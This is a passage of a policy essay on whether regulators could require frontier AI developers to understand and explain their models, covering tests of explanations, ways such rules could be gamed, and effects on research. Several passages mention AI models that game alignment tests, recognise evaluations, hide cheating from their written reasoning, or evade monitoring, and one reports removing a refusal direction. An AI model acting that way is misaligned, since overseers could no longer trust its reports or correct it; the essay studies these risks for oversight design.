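Explaining a model's behavior is also easier in hindsight, because people who know what the model did can usually think of several plausible reasons. A regulator could therefore ask the developer to use its explanation to predict something new. For example, a developer that blames a failure on an ambiguous instruction should be able to predict how often rewording the instruction will prevent the failure, and then test that prediction.

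### Measuring the quality of an explanation

Barez and colleagues have proposed a more systematic way to judge explanations of a model's internals. It includes measures of necessity, sufficiency and specificity. Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly, and a developer says a certain circuit is responsible. If accuracy falls to 18% when the developer disables the circuit, the necessity score is 1 − 18/90, or 0.8. If accuracy is 72% when the developer disables everything except the circuit, the sufficiency score is 72/90, also 0.8.

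The claim that the whole model matters would still do well on both measures, since disabling the whole model destroys the behaviour and keeping it intact preserves the behaviour. Specificity exposes this problem by dividing the effect on the behaviour in question by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of others. If disabling the whole model damages ten behaviours equally, the specificity score is only 0.1. Researchers can also test directly whether a circuit contains unnecessary parts, as *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* did for six published circuits.

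Barez and colleagues would also check how much of the behaviour an explanation covers and whether the explanation changes when researchers rephrase the inputs or repeat the analysis. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) provides statistical guarantees for some of this, but only for descriptions of single neurons, which fall far short of explaining a model's behaviour.

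The measures can conflict. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a small circuit may be readable but incomplete, while a complete one may be too large for anyone to understand. A correct explanation can also score low on necessity if the model has a backup route to the same answer. Barez and colleagues concede that any pass mark may be arbitrary and that applying all their measures could require too many resources for large studies.

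Even measures of the same property can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three common measures of whether an explanation is faithful can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. An invented credit model illustrates how this happens. The model adds 0.6 to an applicant's risk score for missed payments or high debt, but only once if both apply. It adds another 0.3 for a short credit history. An applicant with all three problems scores 0.9. One explanation blames the missed payments and another blames the short history:

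| Explanation | Score with only this factor | Score without this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Short credit history | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Missed payments are the better explanation if "faithful" means accounting for most of the score alone. If it means changing the score most when removed, the short credit history is better, because the high debt would keep the score at 0.9 without the missed payments. Both measures are reasonable. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the explanation's purpose and the legal setting can narrow the choice, though their study of US credit notices left some choices open. A law that required only "faithful" explanations would let each developer choose the measure that suited it.

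### Testing a precise claim

An explanation is easier to test if it includes a precise claim. He and colleagues tested claims of the form "at most three attention heads are enough to carry this information more than 90% of the time". Attention heads are components that move information between positions in a text. To test such a claim, the researchers run the model on one prompt, replace the heads' output with the same heads' output from a second prompt, and check whether the model gives the second prompt's answer.

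They also worked out how many such trials a claim needs. If α is the acceptable chance of confirming a false claim, the minimum is, on average:

log(1/α) / D

D measures how much each trial helps distinguish the real model from the most similar model for which the claim would be false. With α at 5%, confirming a success rate above 90% takes at least about 180 trials if the real rate is 95%, and at least about 5,200 if it is 91%. Researchers ordinarily use a less careful test. When they simply measured success on 100 prompts, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time.

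Before testing, He and colleagues registered 223 claims about seven models with up to 7.6 billion weights, and the number of trials they expected each claim to need. They confirmed 220 of the claims, and for 89% of these the number of trials was within the predicted range. Three models from the same family recalled capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy, but one needed two attention heads for this and the others needed three, so their test scores did not show that their mechanisms differed.

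They applied the same approach to a safety behaviour. In the five models that most often refused harmful requests, they looked for a single activation direction on which refusal depended. Removing it cut the refusal rate, which had ranged from 65% to 91% across the models, to at most 1.4%. For each model, 120 to 200 trials were enough to confirm the claim.

This is the best available example of a test that a law could use, because the developer has to make a claim that could turn out to be false. The developer can't pass just by claiming that the whole model matters, because the claim has to say how many heads are enough. But the guarantee covers only inputs like those in the trials, so the test does not meet Hubinger's demand for a worst-case standard. The method also favours explanations that researchers can test by intervening inside a model, whereas Hubinger wanted to leave room for other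 kinds.

### What evidence could show compliance?

A regulator also has to turn these ideas into rules that developers can follow. In *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues (2024) describe a ten-week experiment in writing such rules. Each week, a student with a background in sociology and policy drafted a rule requiring explanations. A computer science student then tried to comply with it for models that predicted things like heart disease or loan defaults. She often also wrote a deliberately bad explanation to see whether it would meet the rule.

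The first drafts listed the audiences but not what the explanations were meant to achieve, so it was unclear which explanations would comply. A limit of three lines in 12-point type was easy to check but forced out useful information. The group could recognise bad explanations long before it could agree on what made a good one. In the sixth week, the students and an adviser realised that charts of influential factors showed what information the developer had provided, but not whether anyone understood it. They concluded that developers should also test explanations on people.

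The models were much simpler than frontier models, and Nahar and colleagues warn against generalising from one small experiment. But their point about purpose applies to frontier models too. The main readers of a safety explanation would be evaluators trying to anticipate failures, so the regulator could test whether the explanation helps them do that. Explanation utility measures this, as long as someone other than the developer chooses the new cases.

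### Which tests could go into a rule?

A rule should ask developers for particular claims about specified behaviours, because no test could settle whether they "understand the model". The appropriate test depends on the claim:

| Claim | Suitable test | What a pass would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| We can predict how often the model will do this | Predictions for new cases that an outsider chooses, with and without the explanation | Behaviour in very different situations |
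| This caused the incident | A change to the suspected cause that alters the behaviour as predicted | Failures with other causes |
| This mechanism produces the behaviour | Interventions inside the model, with the claim and pass mark set in advance | Other mechanisms that produce it elsewhere |
| This training data produced the trait | Retraining a smaller model without the data, and another without random data | Whether the full model learned the trait in the same way |

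A regulator could introduce the tests of predictions and incidents now, since they don't require agreement on what counts as a good explanation. Tests of mechanisms are ready for narrow behaviours such as refusal, at least in smaller models. Data removal is better suited to occasional investigations than to every release.

The regulator could meet Hubinger's demand that the standard tighten by requiring claims about more behaviours as a model's abilities grow. For instance, a model that can carry out long tasks unsupervised might need a tested explanation of when it cheats or evades monitoring. The regulator could also raise the pass marks as methods improved, much as the FDA did for clinical trials.

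None of these tests could support a claim that a model has no hidden dangerous aim. Today, a developer could at most report that a thorough search found nothing, and what share of planted faults the same methods detect.

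## How could an understanding requirement be gamed?

A dishonest developer could satisfy the wording of an understanding requirement by submitting a convincing but wrong explanation of its model, without producing the knowledge lawmakers wanted. An honest developer could also submit a wrong explanation, because some interpretability methods give convincing results whether or not they have found anything. Training may have shaped the model's internals to look harmless, which could mislead either developer. Fines might deter developers from lying, but would not correct honest mistakes.

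### Choosing a flattering explanation

A common way to explain a complex model is to build a simpler one that makes mostly the same decisions. Many simple models may fit about equally well, so a company can choose the one that makes the company look best, much as a lender can pick the most convenient standard reason for refusing a loan.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, tested how much fairer a company could make a model look when explaining its decisions. They trained a model to predict from US census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In the group they studied, the model's rates of predicting a high income for men and for women differed by 13 percentage points. They then searched for a short list of if-then rules that matched the model's decisions but looked fairer. The best list agreed with the model in 91% of cases and had a gap of only 5.8 points.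 On criminal records from Florida, they found rules that halved a racial gap in predicted reoffending, though these matched only 75% of the model's decisions. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) reports similar results for more datasets and types of model, with little loss of agreement.

Explanations of single decisions were even easier to manipulate. Aïvodji and colleagues took 2,634 women for whom the income model had predicted a low income, and whose closest matches in the data showed a gap between the sexes. For each woman, they found rules that gave the same prediction and showed no gap.

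Agreement of 91% leaves plenty of room to hide a bias. If half the people are women, changing the prediction for 7.2% of the women, or 3.6% of everyone, would narrow the gap from 13 points to 5.8. An explanation of a frontier model could likewise account for 99% of the model's behaviour and leave out the 1% that includes sabotage.

This kind of deception works only on someone who sees the explanation but not the model. An assessor who could run the income model would measure the gap directly. The flattering rules also tended to match the model slightly less well on people outside the group the researchers chose them for, which is another reason to test explanations on cases the developer has not seen.

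An assessor needs access to a model's internals to check claims about its features and circuits. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers currently decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing their access. A rule would therefore have to give assessors a right of access that the developer could not withdraw after a bad report. Even then, assessors could not measure a model's honesty as directly as they could measure a gap between men and women.

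### Volkswagen's two deceptions

Volkswagen deceived regulators first about its cars' emissions and then about what caused them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers began work on a diesel engine for the American market in 2006 and realised that they could not meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides with an engine that enough customers would want. So they wrote software that detected the official test and reduced the pollution controls at other times, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, beginning with its 2009 models. ICCT's *10 years after Dieselgate* (2025) puts the worldwide total at nearly 11 million.

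In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published on-road emissions measurements that did not match the official tests. California's regulator, working with the EPA, asked Volkswagen to explain the difference. In effect, they were demanding a root cause analysis, like the one in the EU's code of practice. For about 18 months, Volkswagen replied with data and presentations that blamed innocent technical problems. The regulators asked increasingly specific questions and tested the cars themselves, but the company did not admit to the software until September 2015.

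If regulators cannot check a company's explanation of a failure, a duty to explain may only produce a more convincing false explanation. In Volkswagen's case, outsiders exposed the problem by measuring the cars' emissions in ordinary use. The EPA's settlement later required Volkswagen to do the same tests with the same type of portable equipment, and the plea agreement put the company under an independent monitor for at least three years.

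AI regulators could also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. This would be harder than measuring exhaust, because dangerous behaviour may be rare and difficult to recognise. Volkswagen's engineers knew about the deception because they had written the software, but an AI developer might not know that its model recognises tests, in which case no one would be lying or able to confess.

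### When does a sham report pay?

The Los Angeles Times (2017) put the total cost of the scandal to Volkswagen at about $21 billion. A company may risk even a loss that large if it thinks it is unlikely to be caught.

The firm in the earlier example faced an expected loss of $60 million from a possible hidden fault, and could study its model and repair any fault for an expected $130 million. If the law required the study before release, the firm could instead write a sham report for $5 million. It would still face the $60 million expected loss, because any fault would remain, and it would pay a $1 billion fine if the regulator caught it.

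| Chance that the regulator catches the sham | Expected cost of the sham | Expected cost of an honest study |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $85 million | $130 million |
| 6.5% | $130 million | $130 million |
| 20% | $265 million | $130 million |

The honest study is cheaper than the sham only if the chance of being caught exceeds 6.5%. A regulator that examined one report in ten and recognised half the shams among them would catch only 5% of all shams, so it would have to examine more reports or get better at recognising shams. The size of the fine matters just as much. With a fine of $500 million, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 13%. With a fine below $65 million, the sham would be cheaper even if the firm were certain to be caught, unless the regulator also stopped it from selling the model.

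Wrongful fines weaken the incentive to be honest. If an honest firm has a 4% chance of being fined by mistake, its expected cost rises to $170 million, and the chance of catching a sham must exceed 10.5% for honesty to be cheaper. Such mistakes are likely because experts disagree about what counts as a good explanation, so the law should punish firms for lying, not for being wrong. Anthropic's (2026) proposed framework for regulating advanced AI would ban intentionally false or materially misleading statements about required evaluations. It would also fine companies that fail to carry out those evaluations, with penalties that increase with worldwide revenue.

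A ban on intentional falsehoods would not catch a developer that never tests its explanation, because the developer would not know the explanation was false. The law that let the maker of Banbar keep selling his useless diabetes remedy had the same weakness. The regulator should therefore also require developers to record how they tested each claim and which explanations they rejected, and fine them if the record is missing.

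Whistleblowers can raise the chance of detection at little cost to the regulator. The US charges against Volkswagen describe a conspiracy that lasted nearly ten years. They allege that engineers explained the software to managers in 2012 and that the managers encouraged them to keep concealing it, so several people knew enough to expose the scheme. Anthropic's framework would require AI developers to provide anonymous internal channels for reporting concerns, and would prohibit retaliation and contracts that restrict employees from reporting to the authorities. These protections help expose reports that employees know are false, but not errors that everyone at the company believes.

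### Evaluator shopping

A regulator would probably rely on outside evaluators to check many of the reports, and a company that can choose its evaluator will be tempted to choose a lenient one. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 30% chance of accepting a particular sham report. That is the report's chance of passing if the regulator assigns one evaluator, but if the company can quietly try up to five, the chance that at least one accepts it rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

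*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, which did not reflect the real risk.

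Anthropic also warns of "evaluator shopping". It suggests that government agencies should rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a separate body collect fees from the companies, then choose and pay the evaluators. They would also ban evaluators from selling advice to companies they evaluate, similar to the restrictions US law has placed on financial auditors since 2002.

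Other proposals deal with evaluators' personal and commercial interests. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which opposes any payment that depends on the findings and calls for evaluators to have full editorial control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that a lead auditor hold no direct equity in the company under audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclose it. This compromise is practical because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it.

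The shortage of experts also limits random assignment. If only a handful of organisations can examine a model's internals, the regulator has few to choose from, and choosing at random does not help if they all make the same mistakes. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators the way forensic laboratories test their staff, by mixing simulated cases into their ordinary work without identifying them. A regulator could adapt this by including false explanations of models with planted flaws. The share that evaluators caught would provide an estimate of the chance of detection, on which the calculation about shams depends. That estimate would be too high if companies wrote more convincing shams than the regulator did.

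For now, companies generally choose their own evaluators. A California law of September 2026, SB 813, lets the state recognise qualified evaluators but does not require developers to use them. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive access like an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argues that these provide less than the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

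### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Even a capable evaluator with full access may accept a wrong explanation if the whole field trusts an unreliable method. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive without being faithful to what the model did.

Neuroscientists demonstrated this in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 10,000 places has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 will seem to respond.

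*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in AI. In one of its examples, a probe on BERT, an early language model, could predict better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, even though BERT's weights were random. A network with random weights has learned nothing about films, but "wonderful" and "terrible" still produce different activations in it, and the probe can learn to tell them apart.

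Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with up to 7 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They scored each feature's label by how well it predicted where the feature would be active. The scores were often similar for the trained and random versions, especially among the larger models. Features in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words, while those in the trained networks became more varied in later layers. The autoencoders had found real patterns in the text, but a high score did not show that they had found anything the model had learned.

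In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, the autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation in the data, yet three of the four designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth found 43%. They also ran autoencoders on real language models while keeping important parts of the autoencoders at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did as well as the fully trained ones in a test of editing the model's knowledge.

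A rule that accepted such scores as proof of understanding would therefore reward explanations that explain very little, and the developers who submitted them might sincerely believe them. An easy remedy is to require developers to apply the same method to a randomised copy of the model and report both results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such comparisons but describes them as a low bar. They can show that a finding depends on what the model learned, but the explanation of that finding may still be wrong.

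### Several explanations of one network

A careful method can also produce too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to answer yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. One way to do this is to check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first". Both always give the right answer, but they are different calculations.

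The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could search it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. The researchers also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found several perfect matches for each algorithm.

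These networks are far simpler than a frontier model. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, but rose steeply with the size of the network. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. If frontier models have the same problem, a dishonest developer could choose the most reassuring of many explanations that fit the evidence, without having to invent a false one.

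Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations may not matter if they are all useful for prediction and control. That seems right for the logical task, where every explanation gives the same outputs for all four possible combinations of inputs. But explanations of a frontier model might fit every test so far and still lead to different predictions about a new situation. For example, one might imply that the model refuses dangerous requests because it recognises the danger, and another that it refuses them because it has learned to avoid certain words.

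An assessor who tests whether an explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes, should therefore look for rival explanations and choose cases where they predict different behaviour. The developer should also have to say in advance how it will choose between explanations. Looking for rivals only works if someone thinks of the right one, and the assessor may not.

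Planted flaws help because the assessor already knows the true explanation. Šekrst and Geld describe psychology experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers then secretly swapped the photographs, and many participants did not notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers knew these explanations were wrong because they had recorded the original choices. An assessor who plants a flaw has a similar record, but nobody has one for a flaw that arose by itself in the released model.

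### Internals that training has shaped

Training a model against a detector can hide a problem from the detector instead of removing it. Evidence from inside the model would then fail for the same reason as a behavioural test the model had learned to pass. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is already hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment tests that companies report.

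The main remedy is to keep some detectors out of training and use them only for assessment. A regulator could require developers to declare which detectors influenced training, and let outside assessors keep other detectors secret. Assessors would need the training records as well as the finished model to check the declaration. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues on broader grounds that outsiders should have access throughout development, since some of the worst risks may arise long before release.

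This separation deprives the developer of a signal that might have helped it train a safer model. It is also hard to maintain, because a developer that keeps changing its training until a detector finds nothing has partly trained the model against that detector. Assessors would therefore need new detectors from time to time. They would also have to limit how much detail they gave the developer about each finding, although the developer needs some detail to repair the fault.

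Planting a flaw in a copy of the finished model would show whether a detector can still find that flaw. But the planted flaw would not have gone through the training that might have hidden a natural one. A detector could find every planted flaw and still miss a natural one that training had hidden, so the regulator would also need reports of how the model behaves in use, as it did with Volkswagen's cars.

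## Would a requirement slow AI research or redirect it?

An understanding requirement would probably delay some AI models and move money and researchers towards interpretability. How much it slowed research overall would depend mainly on whether developers had to meet it before releasing a model or before training the next one. The longest-running evidence on such effects comes from drug regulation, where economists have argued since the 1970s about how much the 1962 efficacy law reduced innovation.

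### Peltzman's estimate

In the decade before the law, companies introduced about 40 drugs containing a new chemical compound in the United States each year. After 1962 the number fell to about 16. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had caused the whole decline.

Peltzman estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law by assuming that they introduce more when demand has grown. He measured demand by things such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors, worked out how new drugs had followed it between 1948 and 1962, and projected that relationship forward. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) gives the result as 41 new drugs a year without the law, compared with 16 with it.

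Peltzman found little evidence that the 25 missing drugs were useless and that patients had therefore lost little. Ratings by hospitals, state welfare agencies and the American Medical Association suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. He also expected doctors to stop prescribing drugs that disappointed them, so if the law had kept out bad drugs, new drugs should have held their sales better afterwards, but they did not. According to *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985), Peltzman put the law's cost to consumers at $350 million to $450 million a year and its benefit at only $100 million. He compared the net effect to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

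### What the critics found

Peltzman attributed the entire gap between his forecast and the actual number to the law, so his estimate includes the effects of anything else that changed around 1962. The thalidomide disaster, for example, made doctors and companies more cautious. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Gieringer points out that the decline began some months before the law took effect, and that other countries had a similar decline.

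The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, argued in 1974 that the number of important new drugs had barely changed in 22 years. That would mean the law had mostly kept out minor drugs, so the average new drug should have become more successful. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas report in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that the 233 new drugs of 1957–1961 accounted for 20% of drug sales at the end of that period, while the 76 of 1967–1971 accounted for 5.5%. The average share per drug therefore fell slightly, from 0.086% to 0.072%. These figures don't support Schmidt's claim, though sales are a poor measure of medical value, because a vital drug for a rare disease sells little and people once spent heavily on worthless patent medicines.

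Grabowski and colleagues then used Britain to estimate how much of the decline would have happened anyway. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. The figures below count drugs that were discovered and introduced in the same country, per $10 million of research spending at 1963 prices:

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 2.32 | 4.08 |
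| 1962–66 | 0.54 | 2.32 |
| 1966–70 | 0.39 | 1.44 |
| 1970–74 | 0.29 | 0.61 |

By the late 1960s, American productivity had fallen sixfold and British productivity almost threefold. If the British decline shows what would have happened in America without the 1962 law, the law accounts for the remaining factor of about two. Grabowski and colleagues conclude that the law at least doubled the cost of each new drug. Britain's productivity then fell faster than America's in the early 1970s, when Britain's own efficacy requirement began.

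The comparison has weaknesses. It includes only two British years before 1962. British companies that wanted to sell in America also had to meet American rules, which would make the estimate too low. The comparison also treats clinical trials purely as a cost. The table counts only drugs, but some of the extra money paid for finding out whether they worked, which was the purpose of the law.

### What later work supports

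Later studies support a weaker version of Peltzman's claim. Gieringer cites a study by Steven Wiggins that used only data from the 1970s and found that regulation had reduced new drug introductions by 60%. But Scannell, in an essay for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, and one law cannot explain most of that drop. The 1962 law probably caused much, but not all, of the decline in the 1960s. It is still uncertain whether patients lost overall, because nobody can count the harm that bad drugs would have done if companies had launched them.

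Part of the burden came from slow reviews rather than the demand for evidence. The FDA's average approval time rose from seven months before 1962 to 27 months by 1967. Regulation's *Rx* (1979), a magazine article by researchers who studied the resulting delays, reported that across nine areas of medicine between 1962 and early 1979, three to four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for meeting performance goals. Mulligan cites research finding that this benefited both patients and companies with minimal loss of safety. An AI regulator with too few staff could likewise cause long delays that did not improve understanding of the models.

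Medical devices offer a cleaner comparison because the FDA has relaxed its rules for some types and not others. Rogers (2025) finds in *Regulating the Innovators* that when the FDA moved devices from its strictest category to the middle one, patent filings and applications to the FDA rose by 140% to 315% relative to similar devices. These percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Fiedler puts the increase at 2.3 new devices a year, from a base of 0.5.

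Rogers found no significant rise in serious injuries after this change, though Fiedler describes the safety results as mixed and somewhat noisy. All the devices were established types, and the FDA had had years to learn their risks. Rogers warns that relaxing the rules early, while people are still discovering how a device can fail, can increase both innovation and risk. Frontier models are much closer to that early stage.

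### Delaying a release or delaying research

A rule that applies before release would slow research less than one that applies before training. Suppose every model has to wait three months while the developer produces its explanations. Customers would get each model three months late, but the delays would not add up, because the developer could train the next model during the wait. The developer would lose some revenue and some of what it learns from customers.

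This could still be expensive. Mulligan estimated the cost of delaying Covid-19 vaccines, which the Becker Friedman Institute summarises as about a trillion dollars in the United States for a six-month delay. If a new model would help scientists find treatments, a three-month wait would also lead to deaths, and the regulator would have to weigh those deaths against the harm that the explanations might prevent. Most models are unlikely to be as valuable as the vaccines, and customers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

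If a rule required developers to explain each model before training the next, the delays would add up. A developer that needs nine months for each generation can train four in three years. If explaining each model took another three months, it could train only three, and after six years it would be two generations behind where it would otherwise have been. People who think AI is advancing too fast may consider this an advantage, but they should defend the slowdown openly instead of presenting it as a side effect of better science.

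### Moving money and people

A third drawback is that developers would spend more on interpretability and less on other work. There are no reliable public figures for the share of research spending or staff that frontier developers devote to interpretability, so legislators cannot yet tell how much a given requirement would add to current spending. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the government would need a clearer idea of which companies make enough effort before it could design good incentives.

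A requirement to do more interpretability research may cost developers fairly little. If a developer spent $10 billion a year on research, including $100 million on interpretability, doubling the interpretability budget would take about 1% of the money for other research. These figures are invented, but a doubling would slow research much only if interpretability were already a large share of the total. A shortage of experienced researchers is more likely to be a problem, because training more of them could take years even if the budget doubled immediately.

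AI systems are starting to relieve that shortage, and Claude already does much of the work when Anthropic examines its models' internals. As AI takes over more of this work, a developer should need fewer specialists and less time to meet a requirement. The work would still use agents and computing power that could otherwise be improving the developer's next product.

Checking the results could then become the slowest step. If agents wrote 1,000 explanations overnight and one person needed half a day to check each, checking them all would take 500 working days, or about two years. The developer could use other AI systems as checkers, but they might make the same mistakes as the agents. Automated experiments would help more. An agent can predict what disabling a circuit will do, disable it and record the result, so people would only have to check a sample of the experiments. This works best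 for explanations that make precise predictions, so automation would help less under a rule that accepted vague ones.

### Models designed to be readable

The costs discussed so far are those of building the same models and then trying to explain them. A requirement might also lead developers to build models that are easier to explain. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for such models for years. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement to US senators, she says that for data that fits in a spreadsheet, such as credit histories or criminal records, a model small enough to write on an index card can be as accurate as deep learning.

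One of Rudin's examples is 2HELPS2B, a score that predicts seizures in critically ill patients. Neurologists look for certain patterns in a recording of the patient's brain activity, add up points for the ones they find, and read the risk from a table. Rudin says no black-box model built from the same data could be more accurate.

Another example comes from lending. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO and several universities ran a competition to predict who would default on a loan. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it, because they did not think an interpretable model could be accurate enough. New algorithms later produced interpretable models for the same data that were as accurate as deep learning and small enough to fit on an index card. If experts had little reason to try building such models because they wrongly assumed they would be less accurate, a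 legal requirement could have given them a reason.

Rudin proposes banning black-box models from decisions that deeply affect someone's life, unless nobody can build an equally accurate interpretable model for the task. She accepts that language generation benefits from very complex models, so her rule would restrict using a frontier model to decide on parole but would not stop a company from building one. London's argument for choosing accuracy over explainability does not count against her rule, which applies only when an interpretable model is just as accurate.

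Making a language model readable still takes a lot of computing power. In 2025 OpenAI trained small models while forcing most of their weights to zero, so that each neuron was connected to only a few others. One task was to close a piece of text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. The researchers found a small circuit that detected the opening mark, recorded its type, and copied the mark to the end. On average, the circuits for such tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

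However, these sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Even at the lower figure, a training run that would normally cost $100 million would cost $10 billion. A law requiring this design for frontier models would come close to banning them. But the trade-off improved as the models got larger, and the researchers had some early success using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. A modest requirement could encourage this research without forcing developers to sell sparse models.

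Keeping a model's written reasoning legible takes much less work, since current models already reason largely in words. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere jointly urged developers to keep it legible. OpenAI had found that when it penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. A rule could therefore restrict training on the content of the reasoning, or switching to designs that pass activations instead of words from one step to the next.

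Requiring legible reasoning is probably the best example of a rule that could redirect AI development with little loss of capability today. The loss would be greater if designs without legible reasoning turned out to be much more capable. Legible reasoning can be incomplete, as Anthropic's work on desperation showed, but it makes other explanations easier to check, and developers who give it up may find it hard to recover.

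### How a rule could misdirect research

A rule could also redirect research for the worse, for example by making developers keep using a method that researchers would otherwise abandon. If a law in 2024 had required sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind could not have cut back its work on them so easily when ordinary probes did better. The law also would not have covered natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026.

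Other safety work might suffer too. Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers, 20 of whom study model internals, and a new law creates enough of that work for 40. Until it can hire more, the developer will probably move 20 people from work such as testing models, monitoring them in use and preventing them from escaping their controls. The Federation of American Scientists favours interpretability but says a strong safety strategy also needs these other kinds of work. Researchers such as Dan Hendrycks, who doubt that studying circuits will produce much, would expect moving these people to make models more dangerous.

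The developer could avoid this loss by moving people from product research instead. But a law cannot easily make it do so, and a company under commercial pressure will want to take them from other safety work. A regulator could limit the damage by phasing in the requirement as more researchers are trained, and by accepting tests and monitoring instead of an explanation of the model wherever they can settle the same safety question.

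Developers might also choose to explain whatever is easiest. They could satisfy a rule that demanded 50 tested explanations with 50 good accounts of how a model recalls capital cities. Drug companies have responded to incentives in a similar way. In *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, Danzon and Keuffel (2014) explain that the fixed costs of approval discouraged companies from developing drugs for rare diseases. In 1983 Congress therefore offered seven years of market exclusivity and a 50% tax credit for clinical testing. By 1998 there were more than five times as many drugs for rare diseases as in 1979, while the number of other drugs had less than doubled. But some companies obtained the benefits for minor uses of drugs that had large overall markets and that they would probably have developed anyway.

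The incentive seems to have both moved real research towards rare diseases and rewarded some drugs that did not need it. An AI regulator could reduce the second effect by choosing which behaviours developers must explain.

### When does it pay to be explainable?

Audits can give companies a reason to make their AI less readable. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, model a firm whose algorithm may harm the public. The firm chooses how explainable to make the algorithm, x, and how hard to work on preventing misconduct, which determines the probability p that there is none. It tries to minimise its expected cost:

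C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) × m × η(x) × F

C is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it would naturally be. Ψ is the cost of preventing misconduct, which falls as explainability rises because the firm can find faults more easily. The last part, the expected fine, is the product of the chance of misconduct, the chance of an audit (m), the chance that the audit detects the misconduct (η), and the fine (F).

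Explainability helps a firm find its own faults but may also help the regulator find them. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance of misconduct, a 50% chance of an audit and a fine of $1 billion. If making the algorithm explainable raises the auditor's chance of detecting misconduct from 20% to 50%, the expected fine rises from $10 million to $25 million. The firm will then prefer an opaque algorithm unless explainability saves it at least $15 million in other ways. If the auditor's chance rises only to 30%, the required saving is $5 million.

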